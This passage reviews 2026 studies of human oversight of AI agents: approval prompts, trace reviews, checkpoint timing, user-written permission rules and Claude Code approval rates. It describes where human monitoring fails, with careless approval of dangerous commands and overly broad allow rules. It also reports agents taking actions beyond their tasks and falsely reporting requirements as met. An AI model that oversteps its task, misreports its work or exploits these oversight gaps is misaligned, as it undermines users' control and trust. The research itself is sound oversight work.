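People approved fewer unsafe requests partly because they became more cautious and partly because they got better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones. With the approval rate for harmless requests as h and the rate for unsafe requests as f, d′ rises from about 1.26 with the short description to 1.77 with the organised facts.

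Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the benefit of organising those facts is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the organised screen than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analyses and call them exploratory. On the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests whether they used the organised screen or the log.

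Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which is probably far more than in ordinary use. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are unsafe. At the measured rates, people would approve five or six of the unsafe requests with the short description and two or three with the organised facts. But with the organised facts they would also refuse about 140 harmless requests instead of 83, and if every decision took the median time, they would spend about nine hours instead of four and a half. The extra time and refusals could be worthwhile for payments and deletions, but are unlikely to be for every file the agent opens.

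### Reviewing a finished task

A person who checks an agent's work only at the end can usually read a trace, a record of the agent's steps that often includes screenshots and the agent's stated reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of traces from a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

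In the first study, participants supervised the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. The most common error was estimating the youth price when the agent couldn't find it. This happened six times, and participants noticed it three times.

The second study compared three summaries of the trace. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The summaries came with different tasks, so the difference may partly reflect how hard those tasks were. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible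 plan and still misread a price.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, linking each item to the relevant part of the trace. Participants judged four results with the new interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the results were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when they recognised a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
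| Confidence when they accepted a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy was two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface, so the gain came entirely from accepting more of the correct results. Participants found errors faster, but they were also more confident when they missed one.

The researchers suspect that green check marks beside the requirements added to this false confidence. The interface showed a check mark even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Hossain and colleagues' organised screen avoided this problem by taking its facts from a separate record of what the agent had done. The trace experiment had only 12 participants, so its estimates of all these effects are rough.

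Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *From Review to Reuse*. They showed 20 participants a graph of the agent's completed steps, and participants could open each step to see its inputs and outputs. Participants correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it. The graph helped most when the error changed its shape. In one task, for example, the agent failed to write non-fiction books to a third sheet, so the graph had no branch for that sheet. The graph helped less when the agent had mistaken a fictional place for a European one, because the steps looked normal.

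However, every task that participants reviewed contained an error. Someone who distrusted every result would have scored 100%, so the experiment can't show whether the graph helped people tell correct results from wrong ones or only made them more suspicious. Participants were right in 17 of the 23 sessions in which they compared sources, such as the original request and the output, but in only 1 of the 10 in which they looked at the output alone. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the spreadsheet and assumed that the agent had done its job. Participants chose how to check, so the more careful ones may have done better anyway.

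### When to ask for confirmation

An early check can stop an error before the agent builds on it, but every check takes time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) modeled this trade-off in *When Should Users Check?* They first watched eight people supervise agents and saw a regular pattern. People check whether the current state looks right. If it doesn't, they look through the steps since the last check for the first wrong one, tell the agent how to correct it, and wait while the agent redoes the work from there.

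Suppose that the next check comes after n steps and the agent gets each step right with probability p. Let c be the time to confirm, d the time to inspect one step and r the time to redo one. The first error falls on step m with probability p^(m−1)(1 − p). The person then inspects m steps, and the agent redoes n − m + 1. The expected time for this stretch is

c + Σ p^(m−1)(1 − p)[md + (n − m + 1)r], summed over m from 1 to n

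The model then adds the expected time for the remaining steps, including any redone step that goes wrong again. To choose the checks, it works backwards from the end of the task, finding the fastest next check from each point. It leaves out the time to explain a correction, because the person has to correct every error no matter when they find it.

As an illustration, take a task of eight steps in which confirming takes 8 seconds, inspecting a step takes 4 and redoing one takes 20. The expected times, not counting the agent's first attempt at each step, are:

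| | Agent right on 87.5% of steps | Agent right on 99% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Check every step | 101 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Check every second step | 82 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Check only at the end | 136 seconds | 17 seconds |

An agent that gets 87.5% of steps right completes an eight-step task without an error only 34% of the time, so a person who checks only at the end often has to search at length for the error and redo much of the work. With a more reliable agent, most intermediate checks find no errors.

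Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent in online shopping, image editing and a cooking video game. The agent was right on 87.5% to 93% of steps, depending on the task. Intermediate checks at the points the model chose reduced the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with one check at the end to 229 seconds. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks.

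These results measure time rather than safety. The model assumes that people who check a state judge it correctly, and it treats everything before the last check as correct. In the preliminary study, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, and the trace experiments suggest that people can miss many more. A missed error would also misdirect the next search. The model further assumes that the agent can redo a step, but redoing a step doesn't undo an email sent to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

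Adding checks everywhere isn't a safe alternative, since people may stop reading them, as with other frequent alerts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system referring 500 actions a day to a reviewer can be less safe than one referring five.

If early errors do the most harm, the best time to consult the user may be before the agent starts. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), people using a spreadsheet agent answered 88 of the 99 questions it asked about what they wanted. Only 2 of the 24 participants edited its plan, although 14 praised the option. *Waypoint* (2026) tested a tool that lets developers comment directly on parts of a coding agent's plan. Of 16 participants, 15 found it easier to give feedback with this tool than with the agent's usual plan screen, but they still reviewed plans selectively. People seem to find it easier to answer a specific question than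 to look for problems in a whole plan.

### Rules that people write in advance

Standing rules could reduce the number of prompts and let people decide at a calm moment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules in a preregistered experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and the other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, went beyond them.

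One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the group. A third group first wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| | Prompts per person | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when the agent asked |
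|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| A model refers some actions | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| People write rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

People who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of excess actions. After adjustment, their share was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who had to approve each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with a model, but this difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

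The rules blocked little because 114 of the 140 were "ask". Even for private information, where every action in the simulated day went too far, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". The agent carried out 148 excess actions in this group, of which people had approved 133 when it asked and 15 went through under an "allow" rule.

The reason these people approved more when asked is less clear. They saw prompts only for types of action they had marked "ask", so those most opposed to an action may have blocked it with a "never" rule instead. But this selection can't explain the whole difference. Even if people had seen and refused every action their "never" rules blocked, their approval rate would have been 58%, still well above the other groups'. They may have felt they had already dealt with the risk by writing a rule, though Yan didn't test this. Yan also added people to this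 group after the original random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. The most popular excess action was phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Others contradicted what participants had said they wanted. Before the task, participants who wrote rules had judged examples of the same actions. In 56 cases, the agent later asked about an excess action to which they had answered "never", and they approved it in 24 of those cases.

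Developers seem to have the opposite problem, writing rules that allow too much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing certain shell commands, and that many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. OpenAI likewise found that a sizable minority of the internal users of its coding agent, Codex, allowed every command that began with "python".

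### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Such rates could mean that people approve without looking, or equally that nearly all the requests are harmless. If 3% of prompts are unsafe, users who refuse exactly those prompts have the same 97% approval rate as users who refuse 3% of prompts at random, but the second group approves 97% of the unsafe prompts.

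To measure how people respond to requests known to be dangerous, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

This is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97%, but it may exaggerate the problem. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole fall. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people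 with the most basic screen refused 45% of unsafe requests. But they had nothing else to do, and half of their requests were unsafe, so they had more reason to look closely.

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may be easier to judge than commands, but users may also reject a plan just to ask for changes.

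Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be replacing approval of each action with general supervision, in which case the number of manual approvals would be a poor measure of how closely they watch. But more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention, because users who have turned off approval prompts can't stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead. Anthropic adds that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the difference may reflect users adjusting the settings to their preferences as they got to know the product.

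Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the finished code can't replace checking the actions, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

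Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after adjustment for how often and how long they had used agents. People who rely heavily on agents may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, so knowing of a problem probably doesn't cause carelessness. The figures come from developers' own reports of their habits, and quickly approving a harmless type of action can be sensible.

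Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what an agent has changed in the code, less often approved sensitive actions without a close look. This held for four types of action, including destructive commands and access to secret files. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve.
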